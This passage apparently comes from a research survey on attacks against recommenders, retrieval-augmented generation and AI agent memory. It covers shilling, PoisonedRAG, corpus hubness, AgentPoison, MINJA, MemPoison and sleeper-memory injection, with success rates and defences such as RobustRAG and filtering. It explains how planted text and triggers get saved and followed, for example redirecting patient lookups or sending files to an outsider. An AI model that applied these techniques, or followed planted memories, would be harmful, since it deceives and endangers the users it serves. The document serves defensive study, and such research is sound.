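| Fake user 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.97 | 1.0 |

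Suppose the system predicts Alice's rating of a book by averaging the ratings of the three people most similar to her. Without the fake users, it predicts (0.0 + 0.2 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.13 for Eve's book and recommends something else. Adding the fake users leaves every real customer's ratings unchanged, but the three profiles closest to Alice's are now the two fakes and real user 1, so the prediction rises to (1.0 + 1.0 + 0.0) / 3 = 0.67.

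Eve has copied real people's tastes almost exactly here, which an outsider could rarely do. Three other attacks need less information:

- In a random attack, the fake users give the target product the highest rating and rate everything else at random around the system's overall average.
- In an average attack, they rate each other product around that product's own average, which many sites display publicly.
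- In a bandwagon attack, they also give top ratings to a few bestsellers. Many real customers have rated the same bestsellers, so the fake profiles resemble a large part of the population.

The bandwagon attack is especially easy to mount. Mobasher, Burke and colleagues (2005) point out in *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems* that an attacker can find out what is popular without any data from the system itself.

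### A hundred fake film fans

In *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, Lam and Riedl (2004) tested random and average attacks on data from MovieLens, their research group's film recommender. The data covered 7,463 users and about a million ratings. They chose 22 films to promote and added 25, 50 or 100 fake users, who each rated every film.

They first tested a system that compares users with one another, as in the bookshop example. Before the attack, users' top 40 recommendations contained an average of 0.57 of the 22 films. After an average attack with 100 fake users, the top 40 contained about 11.5. Twenty-five fake users, equal to 0.3% of the real ones, raised the number to about 8. The cruder random attack with 100 fake users raised it to about 10, so detailed knowledge of the ratings helped but was far from essential.

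A second system compared films instead of users. It predicted Alice's rating of a film from her ratings of other films that people tended to rate similarly. Fake users can alter only part of a film's pattern of ratings, and they can't change Alice's ratings of other films. Even the strongest attempt to promote the 22 films left, on average, fewer than one of them in a user's top 40. Lam and Riedl recommended that operators prefer this design.

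Its advantage depended partly on which attacks they had tried. Mobasher and colleagues later designed an attack that gives top ratings to products popular with a particular group, such as Harry Potter fans, and low ratings to everything else. They report that it was highly successful against systems that compare products. *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering* found that widely used nearest-neighbour methods were very easy to manipulate, and proposed alternatives that were relatively robust.

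Two of Lam and Riedl's other results matter for any system that selects by learned preference. In the system that compared users, films with few ratings were the easiest to push into the recommendations. This is a problem because sellers most want to promote new products, which have few ratings. Lam and Riedl suggested starting new films off with ratings from professional critics or trusted volunteers. The attacks also had little effect on overall accuracy, raising the average prediction error by at most 0.023 points on a five-point scale. An operator who watched only that number could easily miss an attack that had filled a quarter of the recommendations with the attacker's chosen films.

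A manipulated recommendation can also lead honest users to submit ratings that support it. Lam and Riedl cite an earlier experiment in which people's ratings moved towards the system's predictions, even when those predictions were false.

The researchers did not try to hide their fake users, and an operator could have spotted accounts that had rated all 3,404 films. Li, Wang and colleagues studied a more careful attacker in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering* (2016). They targeted a type of recommender that learns a short list of numbers for every user and every film, then multiplies the two lists to predict a rating. They calculated how changes to the fake ratings would alter what the system learned, and used this to find the ratings that served the attacker best.

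The strongest version did more damage than random ratings, but its fake users chose films in an unnatural way, and a standard statistical test distinguished them from real ones. A second version also favoured ratings that a normal user might give. It did only slightly less damage, and the same test could not distinguish its fake users from real ones. Other tests might still detect them. The study assumes an attacker who knows the algorithm, its settings and the existing ratings, so its results describe a worst case more than a typical one. Li and colleagues suggest looking for unusual correlations within a profile, but they did not test this defence.

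### A limit on what new raters can do

If fake users can look real, an operator can instead limit how much harm any user can do. Resnick and Sami (2008), in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, summarize the influence limiter, a method they introduced a year earlier. It tracks how each rater has affected the predictions made for a particular user, regardless of whether the rater's profile looks suspicious.

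When a rater gives an opinion on a film, the system records how far it moves the prediction of Alice's rating. If Alice later rates the film, the system checks whether the rater moved the prediction closer to her actual rating or further away. The rater gains credit for helpful changes and loses it for harmful ones. On the next film, the system limits the rater's effect so that the worst possible harm is no more than the rater's accumulated credit plus a small starting allowance, c/n.

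The operator chooses n, the number of fake accounts to guard against, and c, the most total damage it will accept. With n = 1,000 and c = 10, each new account starts with an allowance of 0.01. An attacker with 1,000 accounts can therefore do at most 10 units of net damage, however the accounts behave. The attacker could earn more influence by rating honestly for a while, but those ratings would improve the predictions by at least as much as the extra influence could later worsen them.

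This protection also limits the influence of honest newcomers. Even a rater with excellent judgement starts with an allowance of 0.01, so at first the system discards most of what that person knows. Resnick and Sami proved that the total information lost from each honest rater grows no faster than the logarithm of n/c. In the example, preparing for a million fake accounts instead of a thousand would raise n/c from 100 to 100,000 but increase the bound on lost information by a factor of only 2.5.

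They also proved that no other method can avoid this kind of loss. A system can't tell a well-informed rater from a lucky guesser until they have rated many items, so if it limits the guesser, it must also limit the well-informed rater. If an attacker can create unlimited accounts, a system that is fully robust in this sense must discard everything honest raters contribute.

The guarantee covers only the immediate effect of a rating on a prediction, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. An attacker might give a rating that does no harm at the time but changes how the system interprets later ratings, and the guarantee would not cover that damage.

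### Systems that read what sellers write

Recommenders built on language models read product titles and descriptions, so attackers can manipulate recommendations by changing that text. In *Stealthy Attack on Large Language Model based Recommendation* (2024), fake user profiles did not significantly increase a product's exposure, even when the attacker had access to part of the training data. Small changes to the product's title worked better. Simple rewriting with GPT raised exposure somewhat, and more elaborate methods multiplied it. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) reports that these attacks require few resources and no inside access, and that attacks developed on one model often work on others.

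A large relative gain can still leave a product rarely recommended. *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (2026) combined altered titles with planted user histories. On the Beauty dataset, the target products' hit rate (the share of cases in which they reached the top ten) rose from 0.0105% to 0.0405%, which is almost a fourfold increase but still only about 4 lists in 10,000.

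Sellers control their own product descriptions, so these recommenders are partly back in the situation of the early search engines. *GuardAgent* (2026) describes the same shift towards manipulated text and proposes an AI agent to detect such text. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) extends the concern to recommenders that are themselves agents, and lists better filtering of their memories among urgent research tasks.

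Search engines that write an answer instead of listing pages give website owners a similar incentive to get the model to use and cite their text. Aggarwal and colleagues named this practice generative engine optimization in *GEO* (2023). They rewrote web pages in several ways and measured how prominently each page featured in answers to a benchmark of 10,000 queries. Adding citations, quotations and statistics raised a page's visibility by up to 40%, while keyword stuffing helped little or not at all.

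Favoring quotations and statistics over lists of keywords is some progress, since they often make a page more useful. But they are also easy to add to a false page, and they make it look more respectable than keywords would. A model that prefers text with figures, without checking them, can still be manipulated.

Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr studied openly hostile forms of search engine optimisation in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024). Their preference manipulation attacks placed text on a website, or in the description of a software tool, to make a model favour the attacker's product over its competitors. The attacks worked on the search products Bing and Perplexity and on tool selection by GPT-4 and Claude. They compare the result to a prisoner's dilemma, because each seller gains by manipulating the model whatever the others do, but the answers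 get worse for everyone when all of them do it. Google's spam policies now explicitly cover attempts to manipulate the AI-written responses in its search engine.

### What carries over to agent memory

The more easily outsiders can satisfy a selection rule, the more manipulation it attracts, and several of the rules in agent memory are easy to satisfy. People who write web pages can make their text close in meaning to a likely query, just as they once chose which keywords to include. They can also word a claim so that it sounds like a lasting fact about the user's work.

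Repetition before compaction is also easy to fake, since one author can supply every mention of a claim, like a small-scale link farm. TrustRank gave no weight to endorsements from pages without a connection to a trusted source, and a memory writer could similarly count independent sources instead of mentions. It would still need a way to check that the sources were independent, since one attacker can own several websites.

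Signals that take time or other people's cooperation to earn are harder to fake, but attackers can buy or borrow them. An agent that trusts everything on a reputable domain would also trust a stranger's comment there, or a page published after the domain expired and changed owners. Google's European remedy suggests that an agent could judge a section of a site separately from the site as a whole. A later section covers whether memory systems can use this kind of trust to rank records.

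Any rule that requires a record of good behaviour also excludes some honest sources. TrustRank gave millions of sites a score of zero because nobody linked to them, and the influence limiter discards most of a new expert's first opinions. The only accurate documentation for a small mapping library might be on its author's obscure website. An agent that applied such a rule strictly to its memory would leave out the Python requirement along with the false mirror.

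Lam and Riedl's findings about rare products and average accuracy probably apply to agent memory too. A planted record faces the least competition on subjects the agent has saved little about. One false record among thousands would hardly change a score on a benchmark such as LongMemEval, so a good score is not evidence that a memory is free of planted records.

### No crowd and no spam team

Recommenders can dilute a false opinion with many honest ones. A personal agent's memory serves one user and may contain only one record on a topic, such as where to download some software. The smallest attack Lam and Riedl tried used 25 fake profiles, whereas an attacker who reaches an agent's memory needs only one successful write.

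Links between memories don't replace the judgments of many people. A-MEM links notes when a model classifies them as related, whether or not they are trustworthy. A false note about the mapping library's download server would naturally be close to the true notes about the same library. If a system spread trust along those links, as TrustRank does along web links, the false note would receive trust from the true ones.

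The influence limiter would be hard to copy for a different reason. It depends on repeated opinions from the same rater and on Alice eventually saying what she thought of the film. An agent may visit a website once and never learn whether what it saved was true. Feedback can also mislead it. If the false mirror supplies working software with something malicious added, the installation succeeds and appears to confirm the agent's memory. Agents that revise their own skills have the same weakness.

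An agent with a private memory has one advantage over a search engine because it serves a known user and can start by trusting what that user has said directly. Gyöngyi and colleagues, by contrast, had to inspect 1,250 sites to find 178 they could use as trusted seeds. But a user who asks the agent to save part of a document may be vouching for a sentence that an attacker wrote, much as a good page can link to spam by mistake.

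Agent memory also lacks a central spam team. When Google finds a deceptive page, it can demote it for everyone, including people who have never heard of the attack. Demoting the page doesn't affect an agent that has already read it, because the memory writer has made its own copy, possibly in different words and without the page's address. The developer could look for the same suspicious claim across many users' memories, and a false mirror that thousands of agents saved in the same week would stand out. But this would require access to memories that users have good reason to keep private, and it wouldn't reveal an attack on a single person.

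## What did attacks on document retrieval show before agents had memories?

Many chatbots look up documents before they answer. A retriever finds the passages in a collection that are closest in meaning to the user's question, and a language model reads them and writes the answer. Developers call this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The collection may hold millions of passages from Wikipedia, the web or a company's own files, so outsiders can often add text to it. Attacks on RAG are close forerunners of attacks on agent memory, because both exploit embedding similarity to mislead a language model.

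### PoisonedRAG and its two conditions

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) studied an attacker who chooses a question and a false answer in advance. In the paper's example, the question is who runs OpenAI and the false answer is Tim Cook. The attacker can add a few texts to the document collection, but can't read its existing texts or query the model that writes the answers.

A planted text has to meet two conditions. The retriever must return it for the target question, and the model must give the attacker's answer after reading it. These conditions can conflict. A copy of the question would match it most closely, but it wouldn't lead the model to any particular answer. A false news item about Tim Cook's new job at OpenAI would lead the model to the attacker's answer, but it might rank below true articles about the company.

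Zou and colleagues therefore used a separate part of the text to meet each condition. A language model wrote a short false passage, and they put the target question before it. The question makes the whole text more similar to what the user will ask, and it doesn't contradict the passage because it asserts nothing. The method requires no knowledge of the retriever. A more elaborate version, for attackers who have a copy of the retriever, worked about equally well.

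The researchers tested 100 factual questions from each of three datasets and planted five texts per question. The retriever passed five texts to the model, PaLM 2. These are the results for Natural Questions, which has a collection of 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages:

| Planted text | Planted share of the five retrieved texts | Model gave the attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 100% | 3% |
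| False passage alone | 48% | 69% |
| Question and false passage | 96% | 97% |

With both parts, the attack succeeded for 99% of questions on HotpotQA (5,233,329 texts) and 91% on MS-MARCO (8,841,823 texts). When the researchers tested all the questions on a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages, the success rate stayed between 94% and 100%. A large collection gives little protection, because a planted text competes only with the passages closest to the question.

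On HotpotQA, the false passage alone took 99% of the retrieved places, and the attack succeeded every time. An attacker doesn't always need to add text designed to attract the retriever, since a plain false statement on the right subject may rank high enough.

The headline figures come from a case that favours the attacker, who controls nearly everything the model reads. When the system retrieved more than five texts, or the attacker planted fewer than five, honest passages came back into the context and the attack succeeded less often. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one planted text per question. Its attack and *ToxicRAG* (2026) are both designed to make a single text more effective by presenting the false answer as newer information, so that the model is more likely to give that answer instead of the one in the true passages.

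Zou and colleagues also tested the attack on an agent that could search the collection several times before answering. The attack's success rate fell to 72%, 58% and 52% on the three datasets, probably because the agent searched in its own words rather than with the exact question the attacker had copied.

### Corpus poisoning and hubness

PoisonedRAG needs new texts for every target question. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, had already looked for passages that a retriever would return for almost any question. They counted an attack as successful if at least one of their passages reached the top 20 results for a query they had not used to build it. Against Contriever, a popular retriever, one passage succeeded for 84.2% of the test queries from Natural Questions, and ten passages succeeded for 98.1%. Fifty passages built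 with general queries from Natural Questions also succeeded for 94.1% of questions about finance.

Some geometry explains how one passage can be close to so many queries. Many retrievers score a passage p against a query q by the dot product, q · p, which is the cosine calculation without the final division by the arrows' lengths. One passage's average score over many queries then equals its score against the average query:

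average of (q · p) = (average q) · p

An attacker who wants a high average score across all the queries needs a passage whose embedding points towards the average of the query embeddings. Suppose four queries on different subjects have the embeddings (4, 3, 0), (4, −3, 0), (4, 0, 3) and (4, 0, −3). Their average is (4, 0, 0). A passage with the embedding (5, 0, 0) points the same way, and its cosine similarity with each query is 20 / 25 = 0.8. A passage that matched the first query perfectly would score 1 on that query but only 0.28 on the second. The central passage reaches the top 20 for every query that has fewer than 20 legitimate passages scoring above 0.8, even if some of those passages match the query better.

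This works because all four queries share a large first number. If that number were 0, the average would be (0, 0, 0) and no direction would be close to all four. Real embeddings often share a common direction too. In spaces with hundreds of dimensions, some points are also close to far more points than their meaning justifies, which researchers call hubness.

Hubs occur naturally, but deliberate ones are much stronger. In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) used 25,000 captions to search 5,000 images. The most common natural hub ranked first for 102 captions. An image they altered slightly, using 100 random captions as a guide, ranked first for more than 21,000. Images suit this attack because small changes to many pixels are hard to see. An attacker can only change text a word or word fragment at a time, and the passages Zhong and colleagues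 produced read as gibberish.

Their attack had other limits. Fifty passages succeeded against DPR, another retriever, on only 18.8% of queries when DPR had been trained on the same dataset. Passages built for one retriever almost never worked on another, and they had no effect on BM25, a standard keyword search method. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) points out that the attack also assumes access to a complete training set of queries. A single passage's success rate fell from 84.2% to 11.7% when it had to carry a conspiracy theory. Without such a message, corpus poisoning meets only the retrieval condition. In the PoisonedRAG tests on Natural Questions, it filled 99% of the retrieved places but produced the attacker's answer for 1% of questions.

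Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, repeated this kind of attack with a stronger method on nine retrievers, again assuming that the attacker had a copy of each. Contriever was unusually vulnerable, so earlier results had exaggerated the danger to a typical system. It was difficult to reach users whatever they asked, but easy to reach those who asked about one subject, such as a particular public figure, with at most one planted passage per million in the collection. This is probably because the embeddings of queries on one subject lie close together, so their average is close to each of them. Retrievers whose embeddings crowd into one part of the space tended to be more vulnerable, as did those that used the dot product instead of cosine similarity. The dot product also increases with the length of the embedding vector, so doubling every number in a passage's embedding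 doubles its score.

Hubs that target a single subject are also harder to spot, because they look normal across the whole collection. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler and Chang, 2026) presents a scanner that looks for entries close to suspiciously many queries. In the paper's tests, scanning the entire collection missed some targeted hubs, but scanning each subject area separately found all of them.

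### AgentPoison

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) applied these ideas to agents that learn from examples. One was a driving agent that had a store of 23,000 past experiences and retrieved those most similar to the current request as examples to follow. The attacker adds records directly to this store, each pairing a harmful action, such as a sudden stop, with a request that contains a short trigger phrase. When a later request contains the trigger, the agent should retrieve the planted records and copy the action.

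A hub sits in the middle of the queries in embedding space, while AgentPoison puts its planted records in an otherwise empty region. Its trigger moves any request containing it into that region, where the planted records are the nearest neighbours. Requests without the trigger stay where they were, so the agent seems normal, and its accuracy on them fell by less than 1% on average.

Chen and colleagues tested agents for driving, answering questions and managing health records. In 81.2% of tests with the trigger, the agent retrieved only planted records. The intended harm followed in 62.6% of tests. The paper's abstract gives an average attack success rate of over 80%, which matches the retrieval figure, not the rate of intended harm.

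Even the 62.6% figure is hard to interpret. In one configuration, the health-records agent took the attacker's chosen action in only 7.7% of the cases where retrieval had succeeded, yet the paper reports end-to-end success in 68.9% of all tests. Most of the harm counted in the 68.9% must have happened some other way.

The attack also assumes that the attacker can write to the store, has a copy of the model that computes the embeddings, and can count on the trigger appearing in a user's request. Having a copy of the model is the least strict requirement, since triggers often worked on other embedding models too. Direct write access is the biggest difference from an outsider who can only publish a web page. It amounts to assuming a write success of 100%, so this setup doesn't test how well AgentPoison works when an agent chooses what to save.

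The health-records agent originally started with only four stored experiences, and almost every attack the researchers tried worked well against it, including the weaker ones they used for comparison. They enlarged the store to 700 to make the test harder. A new user's personal agent also has a nearly empty memory, which may be the easiest kind to poison.

### Filters and paraphrasing

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. Gibberish scores high, so a perplexity filter can catch crude corpus poisoning. PoisonedRAG's texts combine an ordinary question with fluent prose. Zou and colleagues found that a threshold strict enough to catch most of them also flagged a large share of legitimate texts. AgentPoison selects its triggers partly for fluency, and it still succeeded end to end in 47% of driving tests and 61% of question-answering tests with a perplexity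 filter in place.

Another defence rewords the user's question before the search, so that it no longer matches the copy in the planted text. This reduced PoisonedRAG's success from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions, from 99% to 93% on HotpotQA and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO. The gain is small because embeddings reflect meaning, which a good paraphrase preserves. Removing exact duplicates had no effect because the planted texts differed in wording. Two advanced RAG systems, designed to make better use of relevant passages, still gave the attacker's answer for 73% to 87% of the questions because the planted texts were relevant.

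### RobustRAG and its vote

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) assumes that some planted text will reach the model. In its system, RobustRAG, the model answers the question from each passage separately, so one planted passage can corrupt only one answer. The system then combines the answers, using a majority vote for multiple-choice questions.

Suppose a user asks which server is the official mirror for a mapping library, and the retriever returns ten genuine passages. Seven name the right server, two name an old one, and one names none. Each passage an attacker plants pushes the lowest-ranked genuine passage out of the top ten. Suppose the first five to drop out name, in order, the right server, the right server, no server, the old server, and the right server.

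| Planted passages | Honest votes for the right server | Honest votes for the old server | Lead | Can the attacker change the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 4 | No |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 | No |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | Can force a tie |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 4 | Can force a tie |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 | Yes |

The right answer is certain to win if its lead among the remaining honest passages is greater than the number of planted passages. This holds whatever the planted passages say, because the proof depends only on the number of votes. With three planted passages, the attacker's own server would lose by 3 votes to 5. But the attacker can instead add those three votes to the old server's two and force a 5–5 tie, so the right answer is no longer certain to win. With five planted passages, the attacker's own server wins by 5 votes to 4.

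Free-text answers are harder to count, since "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG handles them by counting keywords across the answers, or by combining the model's predictions for each next word. With one planted passage among ten, Xiang and colleagues could guarantee a correct result for 69–71% of multiple-choice questions, but for only 26–38% of short-answer ones. These are worst-case figures, and real attacks succeeded in at most 15% of tests. Without an attack, accuracy usually changed little, but the system took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long to answer as ordinary RAG.

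The guarantee falls to zero when half the passages are planted. The original PoisonedRAG attack fills almost all the places, leaving no majority of genuine passages, and Chen and colleagues argue that the defense fails against AgentPoison for the same reason. Xiang and colleagues reply, in effect, that few attackers could take over most of the top results of a web search. That assumption is reasonable for a popular subject, but less so for an obscure software library. *PRA-RAG* (2026), a newer system with provable guarantees, samples small subsets of the retrieved texts and combines their embeddings into a single context, which the model uses to write its answer. Its default test also plants only one text in eight.

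### Retesting the filters

Many other filters have appeared since, often with excellent results. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) examined 21 published evaluations of RAG defences and found a reason to doubt those results. In at least eight of the evaluations, the planted texts contained the target question word for word, as PoisonedRAG's do. Five others had a different giveaway, such as a repeated fragment or an unusual length. A filter can score well on such tests by detecting the giveaway, even if it cannot recognize a false passage that lacks it.

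To check this, Kumar and Sahaym rebuilt RAGuard, a filter that looks at how predictable a passage's wording is and how closely it matches the query. It missed 19.1% of the original PoisonedRAG passages, and 76.3% after they deleted the copied question and changed nothing else. The retriever in their set-up still returned 93% of the shortened passages, so the deletion barely hindered the attacker. In a medical collection, they padded short planted texts with meaningless shuffled words to match the length of the honest ones. The share that got past the first stage of TrustRAG, which clusters the retrieved passages and removes suspicious ones, rose from 0% to 82.7%.

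Twelve of the 21 evaluations also did not report how many legitimate passages the filter blocked when configured as its designers would deploy it. Only three evaluations included a test with the copied question removed. One was *TRIS* (2026), which proposes a three-layer filter.

Tests can also make attacks look more effective than they are. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) compared 13 attacks and seven defences. Most of the attacks worked well on the original datasets but much less well on expanded ones. Defences that combined several methods did best, though they stopped only some of the attacks. *Confundo* (2026) criticises earlier studies for often using very short documents. A real system cuts long documents into chunks before storing them, and a cut in the wrong place could separate the false passage from the copied question that was meant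 to get it retrieved.

### From stored documents to written memories

A document retrieval system keeps the words of its documents even when it cuts them into chunks, whereas an agent's memory writer discards most of what the agent reads and rewrites the rest. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) notes that PoisonedRAG concerns a static collection, so it assumes the planted text is already there. In the formal model of *MemoryDojo* (2026), the system writes to memory after each session, perhaps extracting facts or merging records, and the retriever later searches only the result, not the attacker's original text.

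Each of the attacks above depends on words that a memory writer may remove. Given a PoisonedRAG text, the writer might save "Tim Cook is CEO of OpenAI" and drop the copied question, or save nothing. Corpus-poisoning gibberish contains no fact to extract. A paraphrase could remove AgentPoison's trigger, and a request containing the trigger would then no longer retrieve the planted record. Before retrieval and generation, an attack on memory must therefore get the writer to save the text in a form that the retriever still finds and that still misleads the model.

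Lin and colleagues describe later attacks on memory that do not need the write access AgentPoison relied on. Some need only a conversation with the agent, and others only a web page that it visits. The researchers add that RAG defences mostly examine a single session or retrieval, while a planted memory can return in any number of later sessions.

Rewriting can also weaken those defences. When the memory writer puts malicious text into its own fluent prose, it removes the odd wording that a perplexity filter detects. RobustRAG's vote depends on how many separate passages support each answer, and the memory writer can change that number. It could merge seven true mentions of a server into one record and split one malicious page into three records that all name the false server, which would give the false answer three votes and the true answer one.

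## How does planted content get past the agent's choice of what to save?

Planted text must first get past the memory writer, the part of the agent that chooses what to save. Some agents barely filter at all. They log every task they finish and later use the most similar ones as examples to follow, so an attacker only has to trick the agent into making a mistake, which is then saved as an example. Agents that extract facts and reword them are harder to poison this way, but they do so predictably enough that an attacker can tailor text to get through.

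### MINJA and the agent that logs everything

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack by an ordinary user who can only ask the agent questions. The attack relies on a memory that all users share. Each record holds a question and the reasoning the agent used to answer it. For each new question, the agent retrieves the three to five records with the most similar questions.

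An attacker might want an agent that looks up hospital records to read patient B's data whenever somebody asks about patient A. The attacker asks an ordinary question about A and adds a claim that A's data has moved to B's file. The agent accepts this, looks up B, and logs the question with its reasoning. The attacker then repeats the question, shortening the claim each time until it is gone. The agent keeps looking up B because it now retrieves its own earlier records as examples. The last records pair a normal question about A with reasoning that leads to B. When a doctor later asks about A, the agent retrieves these records and copies their reasoning.

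Dong and colleagues tried this on a shopping agent, a health-records agent and a question-answering agent, all running GPT-4 or GPT-4o. On average, the agents produced the malicious reasoning for 98.2% of the attacker's questions and for 76.8% of later questions that mentioned the attacker's chosen patient, drug, product or term. The second figure ranged from 57.0% on one hospital database to 98.9% for the shopping agent on GPT-4o.

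The 98.2% success rate doesn't measure how often planted content gets past an agent's choice of what to save. The health and question-answering agents save every record, so Dong and colleagues counted an injection as successful once the agent had produced the malicious reasoning. The shopping agent saves only tasks that the user judges to have gone well, and here the user is the attacker.

The agents' memories were also small. The health agent started with four records, and the attacker asked 15 questions for every 50 from honest users. When the number of honest questions rose from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on one hospital database but stayed above 80% on the other and on the shopping site.

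### What a memory writer does to planted text

*MemPoison* tested such attacks on an agent that is more selective about what it saves. The researchers gave a personal assistant 2,000 harmless records and compared a store that keeps messages word for word with memory systems that extract and rewrite their content, including Mem0. Most of the attacks they tested pair a false claim with a trigger phrase, as AgentPoison does. The table shows the results for the personal assistant, with recall and success given as shares of all test queries, whether or not the agent had saved the planted text.

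| Attack | Word-for-word store: end to end | Mem0: saved | Mem0: recalled first | Mem0: end to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | 72% | 57% | 3% | 2% |
| MINJA | 45% | 17% | 14% | 3% |
| Trigger placed beside the claim | 91% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| MemPoison's own attack | 99% | 98% | 98% | 95% |
| False claim with no trigger | 0% | 97% | 0% | 0% |

Extraction defeated the older attacks in three ways. Sometimes the memory writer dropped the trigger, because a phrase unrelated to the rest of the message looks like noise. Sometimes it kept both the trigger and the harmful content but saved them in separate records, since systems like Mem0 break a message into single facts. A query containing the trigger then retrieved the trigger without the harmful content. Sometimes the memory writer reworded the trigger, so it no longer matched the query.

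MINJA doesn't use a trigger phrase of this kind, but it depends on a whole chain of reasoning being stored and retrieved intact. The memory writer discarded some of the steps or stored them separately, and the retriever seldom returned the complete chain.

The fall from 45% to 3% is a better measure of what extraction alone did to MINJA than the gap between 95% and 3%, because MINJA succeeded only 45% of the time on the word-for-word store. The size of the drop also depends on which system writes the memories. On A-MEM, MINJA still succeeded 26% of the time.

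The last row may matter most to a defender. Mem0 saved a plain false claim 97% of the time, and the rate never fell below 87% across all the rewriting systems and all three test agents. Problems in saving came from the odd phrase attached to the false content, not from the content itself. The agent never recalled the plain claim in these tests, probably because the test questions concerned other subjects. An attacker may not need a trigger if the claim is about a subject users will ask about, just as false passages without a copied question often ranked high enough to be retrieved in the PoisonedRAG tests. The messages arrived in conversation with the agent, so the 97% rate is weaker evidence of how often an agent would save a claim from a stranger's web page.

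### Connected statements and names

MemPoison's own attack exploits two habits of a good memory writer.

First, writers keep logically connected statements together. Suppose a message mentions an unfamiliar name in one sentence and a download server in the next. A writer that extracts separate facts can save either without the other. But if a single sentence makes the server's role depend on the name, neither half states the fact alone, so the writer has to keep both or neither. *MemPoison* calls this link a "semantic relational bridge". When the researchers removed it and changed nothing else, the attack's success rate on Mem0 fell from 95% to 0%. It also fell to 0% for the medical and financial assistants.

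Writers' other habit is preserving names. A summary can change every word of "I ran into Priya while I was in Lisbon" except "Priya" and "Lisbon". The researchers therefore chose triggers that a name-recognition model would classify as a person, place or organization. Without that requirement, end-to-end success fell from 95% to 68%. The writer then tended to treat the trigger as a loose string of words and tidy it up, for instance by adding a conjunction. Longer triggers also did worse, because the writer paraphrased or shortened them more often.

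A developer couldn't simply remove either habit, because a memory writer that separated linked facts or changed names would damage legitimate records as well as planted ones. For example, the note "Mapping library needs Python 3.11+" is useful because it keeps the library's name attached to the version number.

The planted record also remained effective as the memory changed. After 40 further rounds of harmless conversation, the attack still succeeded in 92% of tests when the system merged records, 95% when it updated them and 90% when it forgot some of them. Merging did more harm to ordinary use, with the assistant's accuracy on normal questions falling from 93% after 10 rounds to 81% after 40.

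The attack still requires the trigger to appear in the later query, which is hard to arrange. *MemPoison* suggests that an attacker could hide the trigger in a document the user asks the agent to summarize, or choose a phrase the user is likely to type. The 95% figure applies only when one of these methods has already worked.

### Filters and paraphrasing

The researchers then put two defences in front of the memory, one of which was a perplexity filter. Its strictest setting stopped AgentPoison completely and cut MemPoison's success rate to 40%, but it discarded so many legitimate records that the assistant answered only 71% of normal questions correctly. At the loosest setting, accuracy was 86% and MemPoison succeeded 88% of the time.

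The other defence paraphrased each candidate memory before saving it and each query before searching. Across four paraphrasing models, AgentPoison never succeeded, while MemPoison succeeded 77% to 89% of the time. MemPoison still works because paraphrasing models have the same two tendencies as memory writers.

MINJA scored up to 36% in the filter test, twelve times its score on Mem0, so the researchers probably ran both defences on the store that keeps text word for word. If so, the test doesn't show how well a filter works when the memory system also rewrites what it saves.

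### When the model also chooses what to save

In one experiment, the researchers varied the model that answered questions and left the saving to a separate memory system. Claude Opus 4.6 followed the planted record in 88% of tests. In another experiment, they attacked Hermes, where the same model answers questions and decides what to save, and the attack's success rate with Claude fell to 12%.

| Model | Separate memory system: saved | End to end | Hermes: saved | End to end |
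|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92% | 88% | 20% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94% | 85% | 83% | 71% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 94% | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-max | 97% | 82% | 100% | 100% |

Most of Claude's improvement came from saving less. With the separate memory system, it acted on about 96% of the planted records that the system had saved (88 / 92). At the same rate in Hermes, end-to-end success would have been about 19%, so the drop in saving accounts for the fall from 88% to 19%. The rest of the improvement came from Claude ignoring some of the records it had saved. *MemPoison* concludes that safety training may help more when a model decides what to remember than when it reads an existing memory. This is plausible because the model sees a suspicious message in its original form when it writes the memory, but sees only a tidy note afterwards.

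The two set-ups also differ, however, in how they load memory and in what the attacker planted. Hermes loads its whole memory into every session, so a saved record doesn't have to be retrieved by a search. In Hermes, the attacker planted a harmful medical recommendation and presented it as the user's own preference. A model with safety training has particular reason to refuse that, and might have been less cautious about a false download address. Hermes wasn't a harder target in general, since Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3-max both did worse there than with the separate memory system.

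### Who writes the memory in the sleeper-memory study

Pulipaka and colleagues made a similar comparison and got the opposite result. In their sleeper attack, a document contains an instruction for the assistant to save a false memory. They tested 500 false preferences, beliefs and personal details, and 200 memories meant to change an agent's actions, for example by making it send files to an outsider. The assistant managed its own memory in half the tests, while in the other half a separate, cheaper model read the conversation afterwards and decided what to save.

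| Assistant | False preferences etc.: saves its own | Separate writer | Harmful actions: saves its own | Separate writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 80.4% | 97.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 75.0% | 91.5% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 13.6% | 6.5% | 5.5% |
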